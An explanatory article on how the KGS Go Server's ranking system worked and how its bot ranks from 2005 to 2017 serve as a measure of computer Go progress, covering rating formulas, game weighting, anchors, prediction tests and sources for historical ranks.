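# KGS Ratings as a Measure of Computer Go Strength

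## Go ranks, the KGS server, and why programs were rated there

The KGS Go Server (KGS) is an online site where people and programs play the board game Go and receive ranks. From 2005 until about 2017, people who followed computer Go used the ranks programs earned there as a common measure of progress. A bot, which is a Go program with its own account on the server, played whoever accepted a game, and the server ranked it on the same scale as its human opponents. A dated record of these ranks forms a progress series, which shows how far and how quickly programs climbed towards strong amateur play.

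### The game and its ranks

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the empty intersections of a grid. Stones never move, but a player captures an enemy group by filling the last empty point next to it. The game ends when both players pass. Under Chinese rules, each side then counts its stones plus the empty points that only it surrounds, and the higher total wins. Black has the advantage of moving first, so White receives extra points called komi, typically 7½, with the half point preventing a tie. The full board has 19×19 lines, and players also use 13×13 and 9×9 boards for shorter games. KGS computes ranks only from 19×19 games, so a program's results on smaller boards don't affect its rank.

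According to KGS's *Rating System*, the server follows the Japanese ranking standard. Beginners start at 30 kyu (30k) and work down to 1 kyu as they improve. The next rank is 1 dan (1d), and dan ranks go up to 9 dan, the level of the very strongest amateurs. Professional Go organisations award professional ranks, and the server does not compute them. Because kyu numbers fall as strength rises, arithmetic is easier on a single scale, where 1 dan is 1, 1 kyu is 0, 2 kyu is −1, and so on down to 30 kyu at −29.

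The gap between two ranks also sets the handicap. The weaker player takes Black and places extra stones on the board before White's first move, roughly one for each rank of difference. KGS gives the example of a 2 dan against a 3 kyu, who should have a good game at four stones, because the difference on the number line is 2 − (−2) = 4. So if a bot's true rank is 1 kyu, a 4 dan player who gives it four stones should win about half the time.

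Chess players and many programmers prefer Elo, a scale on which a difference in points corresponds to a probability of winning. A player rated d points above another has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)), which is 64% for a gap of 100 points, 76% for 200 and 91% for 400. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Katja Grace, 2013) reports that a Go program in the middle of the range wins roughly 65% of its games against a copy of itself with half the computing power, a gap of about 100 points. Only differences matter on an Elo scale, because adding 1,000 points to every rating changes no prediction. A list of Elo ratings for programs therefore can't show how they compare with people unless it includes some people.

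### KGS and its bot tournaments

The British Go Association's *Go Servers* dates the first online Go server, the Internet Go Server, to February 1992. William Shubert, who created KGS, had been working on a similar site, the No Name Go Server, but found that he could not add features without breaking the software people already used to connect, so he wrote a new server. KGS's *Server History* dates the first accounts to May 1999 and the public announcement, under the name Igoweb, to 30 April 2000. The announcement promised a rating system and a web archive of every game, indexed by the day and time it started. In July 2000 the publisher Kiseido became a sponsor and the site was renamed Kiseido Go Server. It took its present name in September 2006, when a complete rewrite in Java replaced the original C code. The formal connection with Kiseido had ended by then. Documents from 2005 and 2010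 may therefore use different names for the same server.

A program connects to KGS through kgsGtp, software that passes moves between the program and the server. The operator chooses the account name and the machine, and can change either without changing the program. One program can also play under several names. For the annual championship that ran from 2010 to 2017, the rules in *Computer Go Tournaments on KGS* counted the accounts ManyFaces1 and ManyFaces2 as one player, and likewise CzechBot and MoGo, because each pair used the same engine.

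Nick Wedd, a KGS player with administrative powers on the server, organised the tournaments. He held a trial on 6 March 2005, with seven programs on the 9×9 board. His notice on KGS limited entry to people entering programs they had written. He would admit copies of public programs, such as the free program GNU Go, only if he ran short of other entries. GNU Go won. Regular events followed from April, about once a month, on all three board sizes. In his general notes, also titled *Computer Go Tournaments on KGS*, Wedd chose the Swiss system, in which each round pairs players with similar scores and nobody drops out. He preferred a fixed total of time per player because the server's tournament software required each round's start time in advance.

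The last KGS tournament listed at computer-go.info is the 132nd, held on 5 November 2017. Six programs entered, and the Japanese program Zen won. The 19×19 tournament of February 2011 had sixteen entrants. Wedd wrote in *Future Computer Go Tournaments on KGS* that no further regular events were planned and that demand had fallen, particularly since 2015.

The server has outlived the bot tournaments and was still in use in 2026. In 2017 Shubert gave up control, and the American Go Foundation, a charity, became the owner. KGS's *ownership announcement* described it as the largest international Go server based in the West. In *Help Wanted*, Barchilon (2019), the Foundation's vice president, acknowledged a common complaint that many high-level dan players had moved to other servers. That December, *AGF invests in KGS* (Barchilon, 2019) reported that attendance had dropped in recent years. A strong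 bot needs strong human opponents, so these departures matter when interpreting a dan rank from the server's later years.

In 2026 KGS still presents itself as a free service of the Foundation, paid for by donations, with lectures by professionals as well as ordinary play. The online league IGLO scheduled its 44th season for 18 May to 21 June 2026 and allowed games on KGS, although it preferred a rival, the Online Go Server. The British Go Association's *Playing Go Online* recommends KGS for its review feature, which lets two players go over their game together, and mentions online tournaments and live relays of British title matches. These uses are all for human players, and Wedd's tournaments stopped providing regular, dated bot ranks in 2017.

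### Why programs were hard to place

In *Measuring the Performance of Go Programs* (1991), Martin Müller, then at ETH Zürich, pointed out that human players have a widely accepted rating scale but that it is hard to assign such a rating to a program. He suggested measuring programs in other ways. In 1996 he published a set of test positions for programmers and explained his reasons in *Computer Go Test Collection*. A programmer can run the set repeatedly and automatically, and well-chosen positions measure each stage of the game separately. However, the designer decides what the test covers, and solving 60% of the positions, for example, does not give a program a human rank.

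Without ranks, descriptions of strength were imprecise. Müller's introduction to Go in the International Computer Games Association's *Go Information*, written while programs were still weak, states that intermediate players could easily beat the top programs. This is probably true, but it is almost useless for a chart because "intermediate" might cover ten ranks.

David Fotland, who wrote The Many Faces of Go, supplied estimates of how strong programs had been in earlier decades. Grace reports his warning that the data from before bots played on KGS is poor, because programs tended not to enter human tournaments and so never obtained ratings. A point for 1985 or 1995 on a chart of computer Go is usually a well-informed person's recollection. In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, Grace (2020) called the early figures informed guesses but still used them to conclude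 that programs had passed human beginners by 1987. The figures may be good enough for so rough a conclusion, but they could hardly support a rate of progress in ranks per year.

The other part was how the programs played. In 1994 Go Intellect won the world computer championship, then lost all three games against youth players who gave it fifteen handicap stones. Wikipedia's *Computer Go* reports these results and adds that people who understood a program's weaknesses could beat it at much larger handicaps than typical players could. A program might therefore look many ranks weaker against an opponent who had studied it than against a stranger, and three exhibition games could not establish which level was the fair measure of its strength.

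### The case for KGS ranks

KGS removed the obstacle that Fotland described. A bot could play there at any hour, without an invitation or travel. In the server's busier years, a thousand or more people were connected most of the time, so a popular bot could play more games against people in a week than a 1990s program ever played. Its rank reflected games against both strangers who had never seen it play and regulars who had learned its habits.

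The server recalculated ranks continuously from the ranked games of the last 180 days, so a bot's rank could change as its author improved the program. Players already used the same scale for themselves, so a club player could understand "three dan" more easily than a score on test positions. The scale also allowed comparisons between programs that had never played each other. If one bot was 2 kyu and another was 2 dan, their games against humans placed both on the same scale, and the difference in rank predicted that the weaker bot would need a handicap of about three stones. Other people could check the evidence, because KGS kept the games in a public archive and recorded the ranks of bots that entered its tournaments.

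Tournaments between programs lacked this outside reference. Wedd's results for the *First KGS Computer Go Tournament*, held in April 2005, list six programs that each played the other five once on the 19×19 board. GNU Go won all five of its games, and the others won four, three, two, one and none, with each program beating every program below it. The order was clear, but the table would have been the same whether GNU Go was one stone stronger than its nearest rival or ten, and whether the programs were all beginners or all masters.

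Titles collected over several years have the same defect. HandTalk won the Ing Cup, the leading computer tournament of its day, three times in a row from 1995 to 1997, and Zen won the KGS annual championship every year from 2011 to 2017. Either program could have won its titles whether it improved steadily or not at all, provided its rivals did no better. A long series of games among programs could supply Elo differences, which measure the gaps between programs as well as their order, but it would not place any of them on the human scale.

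Grace wrote in 2013 that there "seems to be general agreement" that recent KGS measures were a good guide to strength, but she named nobody who agreed and offered no test of the claim. Her statement is weak evidence that the ranks were accurate. It is much easier to accept that they were better than the guesses they replaced, given how those guesses were made.

The timing was also lucky, because a new method soon brought programs up to ranks that many serious players hold. Older programs relied heavily on hand-written rules for judging positions, and nobody had written rules that did this reliably. A Monte Carlo program avoids much of that work by playing the game out to the end many times, with partly random moves, and counting how often each candidate move leads to a win. Monte Carlo tree search uses those counts during the search to direct more of these playouts to moves that have done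 well so far, while reserving some for moves it has barely tried. According to computer-go.info, Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári published the seminal paper on the method in September 2006. MoGo, a university program of the new type, won a 19×19 event on KGS that December and both 19×19 divisions the following March. More playouts generally bring stronger play, so these programs gained from faster computers as well as better code. According to Wikipedia, the first programs to reach and hold low dan ranks on KGS did so in 2009, and Zen reached 5 dan in 2011.

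### Who relied on the ranks

Hobbyists kept the most visible records. On Sensei's Library, a collaborative Go wiki, they listed bots with the dates on which each had reached a rank and held it for at least twenty rated games in a row. Programmers ran the bots' accounts and made the bots' ranks public by entering them in Wedd's tournaments. For controlled experiments, programmers had other tools. When Petr Baudiš and Jean-loup Gailly studied how much their program Pachi gained from extra playouts, they measured its Elo automatically against another program, where they could hold the conditions fixed. KGS could add a rating of the program's strength relative to human players.

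Writers on the history and pace of AI later used the KGS ranks too. Wikipedia's account of computer Go describes the advances of 2009 and 2011 by KGS rank, and Grace used the server's records to estimate how fast programs were improving. She compared her series with the list at Sensei's Library and found similar progress, about one rank a year. Both sets of ranks came from KGS, so their agreement is a check on how she collected the ranks, but not on whether the server had ranked the bots correctly.

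## How KGS works out a rank from game results

A bot on KGS plays people of many ranks, often with handicap stones. The server converts its wins and losses into a continuous rating, such as 3.3, but shows only the whole grade beside the account, here 3 dan. A 3 dan account may therefore have any rating from 3.00 to 3.99, and two bots with the same rank may differ by almost a full handicap stone.

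KGS's *Rating System Math*, a help page on the server's website, describes the method but omits most of the constants. William Shubert, who wrote the server, discussed some of his choices as user wms in *Oddities in KGS ranking system*, a 2011 thread on the Go forum Life in 19×19. Other players on the forum supplied further figures, some from their own calculations and some from memory, so the evidence for the numbers is weaker than the evidence for the method.

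### From a difference in rank to a chance of winning

For an even game between players A and B, the server assumes that

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(k(R_B − R_A)))

where R_A and R_B are the two ratings, e is the constant 2.718, and k sets how strongly a difference in rating affects the result. When the ratings are equal, the exponent is zero and A wins half the time. With k = 1.3, a player one rank stronger wins 79% of even games, and a player two ranks stronger wins 93%.

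For handicap games, the server subtracts 1 from White's rating for every handicap stone and adds a correction for komi. A 5 dan who gives three stones to a 2 dan counts as 5 − 3 = 2, so each player has an even chance. Komi matters most when the players are one rank apart, because White then usually gives up the komi instead of giving extra stones. In the December 2012 forum thread *KGS ranking system*, yoyoma worked through such a game between a 4 dan in the middle of the grade (4.5) and the weakest possible 3 dan (3.0). The missing komi offsets only half a rank, so White is still 1.0 stronger after the correction and should win 79% of the time.

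Lopsided games like this one arise because the server proposes handicaps from whole ranks. In the same thread, wms called this a matter of preference. He thought it would be annoying if a 5 kyu playing a 6 kyu might get anything from an even game to two stones. The choice has little effect on a bot's rating, because the formula uses fractional ratings and already expects the stronger player to win more often.

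The formula is weaker for large handicaps. In the 2011 thread, a player called uPWarrior gave the example of a 7 dan who gives a 2 dan five stones and 6.5 points. The formula makes this game even, and a sixth stone raises Black's chance of winning to 79%. He doubted that one more stone could matter so much when Black already had five. KGS concedes that the effect of more than a few stones is probably not linear, but mentions no correction. This is a reason to be cautious about any rank that a bot earned mainly in handicap games.

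### How much Elo a rank is worth

Converting KGS ranks to Elo ratings requires a value for k. If a one-rank advantage gives a 79% chance of winning, then e^k = 0.79 / 0.21 = 3.76, and k = 1.32. Setting the KGS formula equal to the Elo formula shows that one rank equals 400k / ln 10 Elo points, which is about 230 when k = 1.32.

Silver and colleagues (2016) gave the same figures in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, the paper that introduced DeepMind's AlphaGo. In the caption to their chart of program strengths, a 230-point gap corresponds to a 79% chance of winning and roughly one amateur dan rank on KGS. They cited the KGS help page for this, so the caption restates its formula and adds no separate measurement.

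The value of k also depends on the players' strength. The help page mentions this without giving numbers, but Labelle's *Elo Win Probability Calculator* (2016) listed 148 Elo points per KGS rank from 30 kyu to 5 kyu and 226 from 2 dan upwards, which correspond to k = 0.85 and k = 1.30. The table has no value for 4 kyu to 1 dan, where k presumably rises from 0.85 to 1.30.

| Ranks | k | Elo per rank | Chance of winning, one rank stronger | Two ranks stronger | Three ranks stronger |
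|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 kyu to 5 kyu | 0.85 | 148 | 70% | 85% | 93% |
| 2 dan and above | 1.30 | 226 | 79% | 93% | 98% |

A straight line on a chart of ranks therefore becomes a curve when the ranks are converted to Elo. By these figures, a bot gains about 740 Elo points by climbing five ranks from 10 kyu to 5 kyu, and about 1,130 by climbing five ranks from 2 dan to 7 dan.

Silver and colleagues also published data that allow a rough test of the conversion. They played several programs against one another, computed Elo ratings from the results, and listed the highest KGS rank that each program had reached. Zen had 1,888 points and a rank of 6 dan, Pachi had 1,298 and 2 dan, and GNU Go had 431 and 5 kyu. Zen was four ranks and 590 points above Pachi, or about 148 points per rank. Pachi was six ranks above GNU Go, at about 145 points per rank. Crazy Stone, at 6 dan and 1,929 points,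 was above Pachi by about 158 points per rank. At 226 points per rank, Zen would have been about 900 points ahead of Pachi.

Rounding explains part of the shortfall. The real difference between a 6 dan and a 2 dan can be as small as three ranks, but even that would make a rank worth only 197 points. Conditions in the tournament also differed from those on KGS. The programs had at most five seconds a move, and Silver and colleagues warned that the version which earned a KGS rank might not be the one they tested. Rating errors are another possible cause. Labelle, who studied European tournament results, argued that these errors make strong players appear to win less often against weak ones than they would if every rating were exact.

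The tournament also provides a measurement that does not depend on KGS ranks. Silver and colleagues entered three of the programs a second time with four handicap stones. White kept the komi, so the four stones were worth three free moves. The handicap raised Pachi's rating by 458 points, Zen's by 525 and Crazy Stone's by 597, or 153, 175 and 199 points per move. The value of a stone rises with strength, as the KGS formula assumes, but it stays below 226. For comparisons between programs of dan rank, 230 points per rank is probably too much, and a range of 150 to 230 would reflect the evidence better than a single figure.

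### Which games count

The server leaves out many of the games that a bot plays. According to KGS, a game affects the rating only if it meets these conditions:

- The game is ranked. Free games do not count, and an account with a dash in place of a rank plays only free games.
- The board is 19×19.
- The handicap is six stones or fewer.
- The game falls within the last 180 days.
- The game has at least ten moves. A shorter one still counts if White saves it, or if it came from automatch, the server's automatic pairing.

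Games against bots count as much as games against people. Accounts with a professional rank cannot play ranked games, so a bot's rank never reflects a win over one of them. A 1 dan can play a ranked game against a 10 kyu if the handicap is within the limit, though a six-stone handicap still leaves a large difference in strength. According to KGS, a win by the stronger player then has almost no effect on rank, while a win by the weaker player can have a huge one.

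Some players leave a ranked game when they are losing instead of resigning, and the server turns these unfinished games into losses only when a player has too many of them. A bot whose opponent leaves may therefore wait a long time for its win, or never receive it. Mef, a forum regular who analysed the rating system in several threads, believed that the server dates a game from its start even when the forfeit comes months later.

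### Finding the most probable rank

The server uses the formula and the list of games to calculate how probable a player's actual results would be at any given rating. It multiplies the chance of winning each game the player won by the chance of losing each game the player lost, then picks the rating that makes this product largest. Statisticians call this a maximum-likelihood estimate.

Suppose a bot has played ten even games against opponents rated exactly 3.0, won six and lost four, and k is 1.3. If the bot's rating were 3.0, its chance in each game would be 0.5, and the probability of the whole sequence would be 0.5^10, or 0.00098. At a rating of 4.0 the bot should have won about eight games, and the probability of six wins and four losses falls to 0.00050. The peak, at 0.00119, lies where the chance of winning is exactly 0.6:

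R = 3 + ln(0.6 / 0.4) / 1.3 = 3.31

For longer and more varied records too, the most probable rating is the one at which the formula predicts as many wins as the player actually had, after the server has applied the weights described below.

Luck can greatly affect an estimate based on ten games. The standard error is 1 / (k√(np(1 − p))), where n is the number of games and p is the chance of winning each. Here it is 1 / (1.3 × √2.4), or about 0.5, so the 95% range runs from roughly 2.3 to 4.3. The server would show 3 dan, but the bot could well be a 2 dan or a 4 dan. A hundred games at the same win rate reduce the error to 0.16. A weaker bot with k = 0.85 needs more than twice as many games for the same precision, because its results depend less on the difference in rank.

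A game between evenly matched players is also more informative than a mismatch. p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the players have equal chances but only 0.064 when one player is two ranks stronger and gives no handicap. A bot that mostly beats much weaker players without a handicap can play hundreds of games and still have an uncertain rank.

The server marks a doubtful rank with a question mark. A player with no losses has no most probable rating, because every higher rating fits the results better, and the reverse is true for a player with no wins. The server then estimates the rank from the strongest win or the weakest loss, so one win over a 4 kyu in an even game produces "3k?". In another KGS example, a player has beaten a 9 kyu and lost to a 1 kyu. The calculation puts this player halfway between, at 5 kyu, but the true rank could easily be anywhere from 8 kyu to 2 kyu. Two or three wins and as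 many losses in close games usually remove the question mark. As the ten-game example shows, a rank without one can still be wrong by a whole grade, so anyone collecting ranks should also record the number of games behind each one.

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that one result does not affect the next, and the forum data cast some doubt on this. For the 2012 thread, a player called ez4u downloaded the complete records of four KGS players and found, at a confidence of 99.99%, that three of them won and lost in longer runs than chance would produce. Rematches may be part of the cause. Another player, yoyoma, pointed out that a 4 dan will collect wins by repeatedly playing the same weak 3 dan, or losses by repeatedly playing the same strong 5 dan. Such runs make a long record less informative than the same number of independent games, so the standard errors above are best treated as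 minimums.

This calculation treats the opponents' ratings as known, but they are calculated in the same way. The server therefore goes through the players one at a time, computing each rating from the opponents' current ratings, and then starts again with the improved values. It repeats this indefinitely because new games keep arriving. If the ten opponents in the example turned out to be rated 3.4 instead of 3.0, the bot's rating would rise from 3.31 to 3.71 without it playing another game. For this reason, a player's rank graph, which the server updates once a day, can move during weeks when the player is away.

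### How old games lose their weight

The server multiplies each game's weight by the certainty of the opponent's rating, which it measures by how sharply the probability curve bends at its peak. A win over a newcomer with three games therefore counts for little, much less than a win over a regular with a long record. The server also gives older games less weight.

The help page does not give the rate of this decay. When daal asked about it in *KGS ranking revisited* in May 2012, another player thought wms had stated a half-life of 45 days, meaning that a game loses half its weight in that time. When moboy78 (2014) raised the subject again in *value of rated games*, yoyoma cited a page on the wiki Sensei's Library that gave the half-life as 15 days for weaker players and 45 days for stronger ones. Neither thread gives the rank at which the half-life changes.

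In the 2011 thread, Mef estimated that for someone who plays at a steady pace, games from the last month provide about 40% of the rating in the worst case, and games from the last three months about 80%. A 45-day half-life gives about the same figures. Within the 180-day limit, the total weight is proportional to 1 − 2^(−4), or 0.9375. The last 30 days contribute 1 − 2^(−30/45) = 0.370, which is 39% of the total, and the last 90 days contribute 0.75, which is 80%. Mef may have started from the same half-life, so the agreement confirms the arithmetic more than the 45-day figure.

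A game's age weight depends on how much time has passed, not on how many games a player has played since. Jasiek (2006), in *Rating History*, quoted wms's explanation that a game must have the same weight for both players or the system becomes unstable. Two players rarely play the same number of games after they meet, so a weight based on later games would usually differ between them. The confidence factor described in the help page seems to differ between the two players, so wms's rule presumably applied only to the age weight.

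### What the delay does to an improving bot

People tend to improve gradually, but a bot can gain a full rank overnight when its operator installs a new version or moves it to a faster machine. The server has no means of knowing this and goes on counting the old version's games. Consider a bot with a rating of 2.5 whose true strength jumps to 3.5, and which keeps playing the same number of games a day against opponents rated 2.5. With k = 1.3 and a 45-day half-life, its rating catches up at this pace:

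| Days since the upgrade | Share of weight from new games | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 11% | 2.60 |
| 30 | 39% | 2.85 |
| 60 | 64% | 3.09 |
| 90 | 80% | 3.26 |
| 180 | 100% | 3.50 |

The account first shows 3 dan about 47 days after the upgrade. A two-rank jump, from 1.5 to 3.5 against opponents who stay at 1.5, takes longer to show, with the account reaching 2 dan after about 27 days and 3 dan after about 110. On a chart, a reader could easily mistake these two promotions within four months for steady progress rather than one sudden improvement. At kyu level, with k = 0.85 and a 15-day half-life, the one-rank upgrade would show after about 16 days.

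Players on the forum disagreed about whether frequent play makes the delay worse. hibbs (2012), in *KGS ranking system*, gave a simplified example without decay. A player with ten wins and ten losses who suddenly improves needs 14 straight wins to reach the about 70% required for promotion, while a player with a hundred of each needs 140. Mef replied that both players would wait equally long if each kept a regular pace, because the frequent player also produces new games faster. hibbs and Mef were each right about their own case, and the table above assumes a steady pace, as Mef did.

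The delay depends on whether the bot plays more or less often after the upgrade. If it plays ten times as many games a day as before, the new games provide 87% of the weight after 30 days, compared with 39% at an unchanged pace. An operator can avoid the old games altogether by putting the new version on a new account. Two bots promoted on the same date may therefore have been upgraded several weeks apart.

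Progress could feel slow at the stronger ranks. A 4 dan player in *Forum for CGoban 3* complained that he had needed 392 ranked games, 67.7% of them wins, to climb the last 0.243 of the grade. He admitted that favourable handicaps made the percentage less impressive than it looked. The handicaps also help to explain the small gain, since the formula would have predicted many of those wins.

The rating of an unchanged bot can drift too. The server treats every player's strength as constant over the 180 days and rates old games by the opponents' present ratings. If a bot beat a 5 kyu in January and that player is a 3 kyu by April, the game now counts as a win over a 3 kyu. Forum member flOvermind pointed out in the 2011 thread that kyu players improve more often than they decline, so the ranks of inactive players tend to rise. The same should hold to some degree for an unchanged bot with many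 improving opponents. New games against the same people would pull its rating back towards the right level.

### The GnuGo2 accident

An operator's mistake gave an unusually clear test of how quickly a rating responds to results. Mef's *A Curious Case Study in KGS Ranks* describes GnuGo2, a bot that had played about 17,000 ranked games in six months and won about 41% of them. Its rating was in the middle to lower part of 11 kyu. On one day in mid-March, a setup fault made the bot forfeit almost every game, and it won 6 games and lost 236. Its rating fell by about a fifth of a rank. After the operator fixed the fault, the bot won about 49% of its next 887 games, and its rating essentially recovered in less than a week.

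Mef took this as proof that the rating of even an account with thousands of games can still move, and that a very bad day does no lasting damage. He compared the losses to those of someone who usually plays two games a day and loses four in one day. Another member, illluck, disagreed and called it "pretty ridiculous" that 236 losses should lower the rating by only a fifth of a rank. Robert Jasiek objected that one could learn little from the case about people who play often. In his experience, they needed to win 70% or more of their games for weeks to gain a rank but could lose one much more easily. Mef answered that nobody had documented such an imbalance, and Jasiek had kept no records of his own games.

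The games from the bad day were only 1.4% of the bot's total, but they were the newest. Under the weights reported on the forum, these games carry about 11% of the total weight with a 15-day half-life. With k = 0.85, the formula then gives a drop of 0.21 ranks, almost exactly what Mef observed. A 45-day half-life would have given a drop of only 0.08 ranks. The close match is good evidence that the shorter half-life applied to accounts at this level.

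The bot's extra wins also help explain its quick recovery. At its usual rate it would have won about 370 of the 887 games, but it won about 435. The 65 extra wins made up for most of the 95 or so wins it had missed on the bad day. If it had only returned to its usual results, the effect of the old losses would have taken longer to fade. Easier handicaps may have helped the bot, because Mef's account suggests that the drop took its displayed rank from 11 kyu to 12 kyu.

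The case shows that a one-day fault makes a small but visible change in a progress series, and that a careful reader of the graph can identify it. It does not show that the rating would follow a real improvement within a week, because a bot that becomes one rank stronger changes its daily results much less than one that forfeits every game. The calculated delay for kyu-level bots is still about 16 days.

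### How anchors fix the scale

As on an Elo scale, game results determine only the differences between players' ratings. To keep the displayed ranks between about 30 kyu and 9 dan, KGS uses anchors, which are ordinary accounts that it has also assigned a fixed rank. According to KGS's *Anchors*, the server first computes all the ratings, then shifts the whole scale until the average computed rating of the anchors equals the average of their assigned ranks.

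Suppose three anchors have assigned ranks of 5, 1 and −3, with an average of 1.0, and the ratings calculated from their games are 4.8, 0.9 and −3.6, with an average of 0.7. The server adds 0.3 to every rating on KGS to bring the anchors' average back to 1.0. The anchors end up at 5.1, 1.2 and −3.3, so an individual anchor's rating can still rise or fall like any other player's.

skydyr worried that an anchor who improved rapidly would distort everyone else's ranks while keeping the same one. In the same thread, hibbs corrected this: the server shifts all players by the same amount, so the differences between them survive. The amount depends on the number of anchors. If one anchor out of fifty gained a full rank, the average would rise by 0.02, and everyone would move down by that much. KGS also reduces the risk by choosing regular players with stable, well-established ratings and removing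 any who stop playing or suddenly improve.

KGS used to publish the names of the anchors. Once the anchors knew that their games set the scale for everyone, they played fewer ranked games and chose days when they were at their best, so KGS stopped publishing the names. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether the group has changed over a given period.

The server occasionally replaces anchors, and most players may then see a small jump or drop in their graphs. Several people in daal's 2012 thread reported that their ranks had fallen without any losses, and one said he needed five straight wins to return to his earlier level. Another had heard of a downward adjustment across the whole server. None gave its size. Such a change affects a comparison between a rank from 2009 and one from 2012, but not between two bots on the same day. A step that appears in many unrelated accounts at once is probably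 a change in the scale, and anyone building a progress series should not attribute it to the programs.

KGS also states that its ranks are not meant to match those of the European or American Go associations, or any others. The server ranks a 2 dan relative to its own users, and the anchoring does not keep that rank equivalent to 2 dan at a European tournament.

### How well the system predicts results

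Shubert, writing as wms, explained that he tested his system by computing ratings from all games except the last month's, then using those ratings to predict that month's winners. The more winners the ratings predicted correctly, the better he judged the system.

For a finer comparison, he had each system give a probability for every game, and added up the natural logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the actual winners. In his example, A beats B and C beats D. System 1 gave A a 50% chance and C a 60% chance, which scores ln 0.5 + ln 0.6 = −1.204. System 2 gave A 80% and C 40%, which scores −1.139, and this is better because it is closer to zero. System 1 would have come out ahead if he had counted only correct favourites, since it favoured C and was neutral about A, while System 2 favoured A but also favoured D, who lost. With logarithms, a system scores better for being confident about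 the players who win, which matters if people use its probabilities and not just its order of players.

He also scored handicap games separately to see whether the system set proper handicaps. One version he tried assumed that each player improved at a constant rate and estimated that rate from the games. This made the program slower and more complex without improving its predictions of future games, so he removed it. He was very happy with the accuracy of the final system but published no scores in the thread.

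Another forum member, daniel_the_smith, proposed in *Oddities in KGS ranking system* that a test should also consider how much data a system needs to reach its level of accuracy. This is sensible for bots, because a system may predict results very well for thousands of settled players and still take months to rank a program correctly after it changes.

Rémi Coulom, who wrote the Go program Crazy Stone, published a larger comparison in *Whole-History Rating* (2008), using KGS games that Shubert had provided. He tested his own method, which treats each player's strength as a curve that drifts over time and fits all the curves to the whole history of games at once. He tuned it and five other methods on 726,648 ranked even games played up to May 2005, then measured how often each one predicted the winner in 2,331,757 later games.

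| Method | Winners predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Elo | 55.121% |
| Glicko | 55.522% |
| TrueSkill | 55.536% |
| Bayeselo | 55.671% |
| Decayed history | 55.698% |
| Whole-History Rating | 55.793% |

Elo, Glicko and TrueSkill update a player's rating after each game and then discard the result. Bayeselo weights all games equally and assumes that strength never changes, while decayed history gives less weight to older games. Decayed history resembles the KGS calculation, but Coulom tested his own version of it rather than the server's system. Whole-History Rating's prediction rate was 0.095 percentage points higher than that of decayed history, just above the 0.091 needed for 95% confidence.

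All the percentages are low because the games were even games, mostly between players of similar strength, and no method can do better than 50% when the opponents are exactly equal. With k = 1.3, a player who is 0.18 of a rank stronger wins 55.8% of the time. The table is useful for comparing the methods, but it doesn't show how many ranks a typical rating is off by.

Coulom found it remarkable that the best predictions came from settings that let strength change very little. Even Bayeselo, which assumes that strength never changes, did better than the methods that update after each game. His decayed history method worked best with a half-life of about 277 days, far longer than the figures reported for KGS. This fits Shubert's experience that a built-in rate of improvement added nothing, and it suggests that counting old games for so long, which frustrated players on the forum, did not make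 the predictions worse overall.

Both tests, however, measured averages over a population made up almost entirely of people, so neither shows that a method tuned for people suits bots. In Coulom's best setting for Whole-History Rating, the typical change in strength over 180 days is only about 50 Elo points, whereas a bot that gains one dan rank overnight gains about 226 on the KGS scale. Coulom listed another drawback of decayed histories, which is that uncertainty grows so fast when a player stops that the rating may make a huge jump when the player returns. This could happen to a bot that its operator runs for a week before a tournament and then switches off for months.

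An average over the whole server also hides differences between ranks. In the 2011 thread, the founder of the rival server Kaya.gs, a 6 dan, wrote that KGS ratings felt very good from about 8 kyu to 2 dan but less so from 3 dan upwards, probably because there were fewer players. He offered no data, but his explanation is plausible. The best bots of the following years were ranked 3 dan or above.

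## Collecting a program's ranks over time

KGS has no public history of bot ranks that reaches back to 2005. In the forum thread *Rank Graph* (2012), Shubert wrote that he kept rank data for no more than 400 days. He saved every result permanently, so he could have recalculated the ranks for any past date, but this would have taken a lot of computing power. An outsider would find it harder because they lack the anchors' names and most of the constants.

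Tracking a program's progress therefore requires ranks that the server or its users recorded at the time. These survive on tournament pages, in the graphs and game archives of individual accounts, and in a list of milestones on Sensei's Library.

| Record | What one data point means | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Tournament page | An account's whole rank around the date of the event | Covers only entrants, many of them without a rank |
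| Account: rank graph | The account's rating on one day | Reaches back only 400 days |
| Account: game archive | The account's whole rank when one game began | Omits the fraction of a rank |
| Sensei's Library list | The date when a bot reached a rank that it held for 20 ranked games | Covers a few bots and only their promotions |

### Tournament pages

KGS shows each entrant's rank in brackets after the account name on a tournament's page. The page for the event of 10 October 2010 lists Zen19 as 3d. KGS does not update this rank, and the page still showed 3d after the account had climbed much higher. According to yoyoma (2012), in *Computers reach 6d on KGS*, a forum thread that continued into 2016, Zen19 had by then entered KGS's list of its top 100 players.

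KGS's *Data Types*, a reference page for people who write software for the server, explains that the record of a game includes both players' ranks at the moment it started. KGS does not say when the ranks in the list of entrants were recorded. The server may store them when an operator registers the bot, which would make them slightly older than the event, but this hardly matters in a series that covers several years.

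Wedd's own report, *Sixty-fourth KGS Computer Go Tournament* (2010), names most of the programs behind the accounts and describes their machines. Combining it with the KGS page gives these data points:

| Account | Program | Rank | On the number line | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zen19 | Zen | 3d | 3 | 2nd |
| valkyria19 | Valkyria | 2d | 2 | 5th |
| AyaMC | Aya | 2d | 2 | 10th |
| CzechBot | MoGo | 1k | 0 | 9th |
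| Orego12 | Orego | 4k | −3 | 6th |

Two very weak bots, WeakBot50k at 21k and IdiotBot at 30k, also had ranks. The other seven of the fourteen entrants had a dash instead of a rank. The winner, ManyFaces2, was one of them, so the event adds nothing to a series for The Many Faces of Go. Finishing places are a poor substitute for ranks. For example, AyaMC finished tenth because it lost its connection before the first round and missed nine games.

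Wedd also sometimes mentioned ranks in his commentary. In *Forty-sixth KGS Computer Go Tournament*, he gave Zen19's rank as 1 dan and Fuego's as 2 kyu, the two highest in the field. Such remarks can help check a rank taken from a KGS page.

A tournament page also may not show a program's best rank, because the program's author may enter a lower-ranked account. Zen's account Zen19S won the January 2016 event (KGS, 2016), but another of its accounts, Zen19X, reached 7 dan that month.

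### How tournaments and everyday games enter

The rank on a tournament page is the account's rank at the time of the tournament, calculated from its ranked games across the whole site. The tournament's time limits therefore don't apply to those games. In KGS's *September 2012 SLOW bot tournament* (2012), each program had three hours for all its moves, but its rank came from everyday games at whatever speed its operator had chosen.

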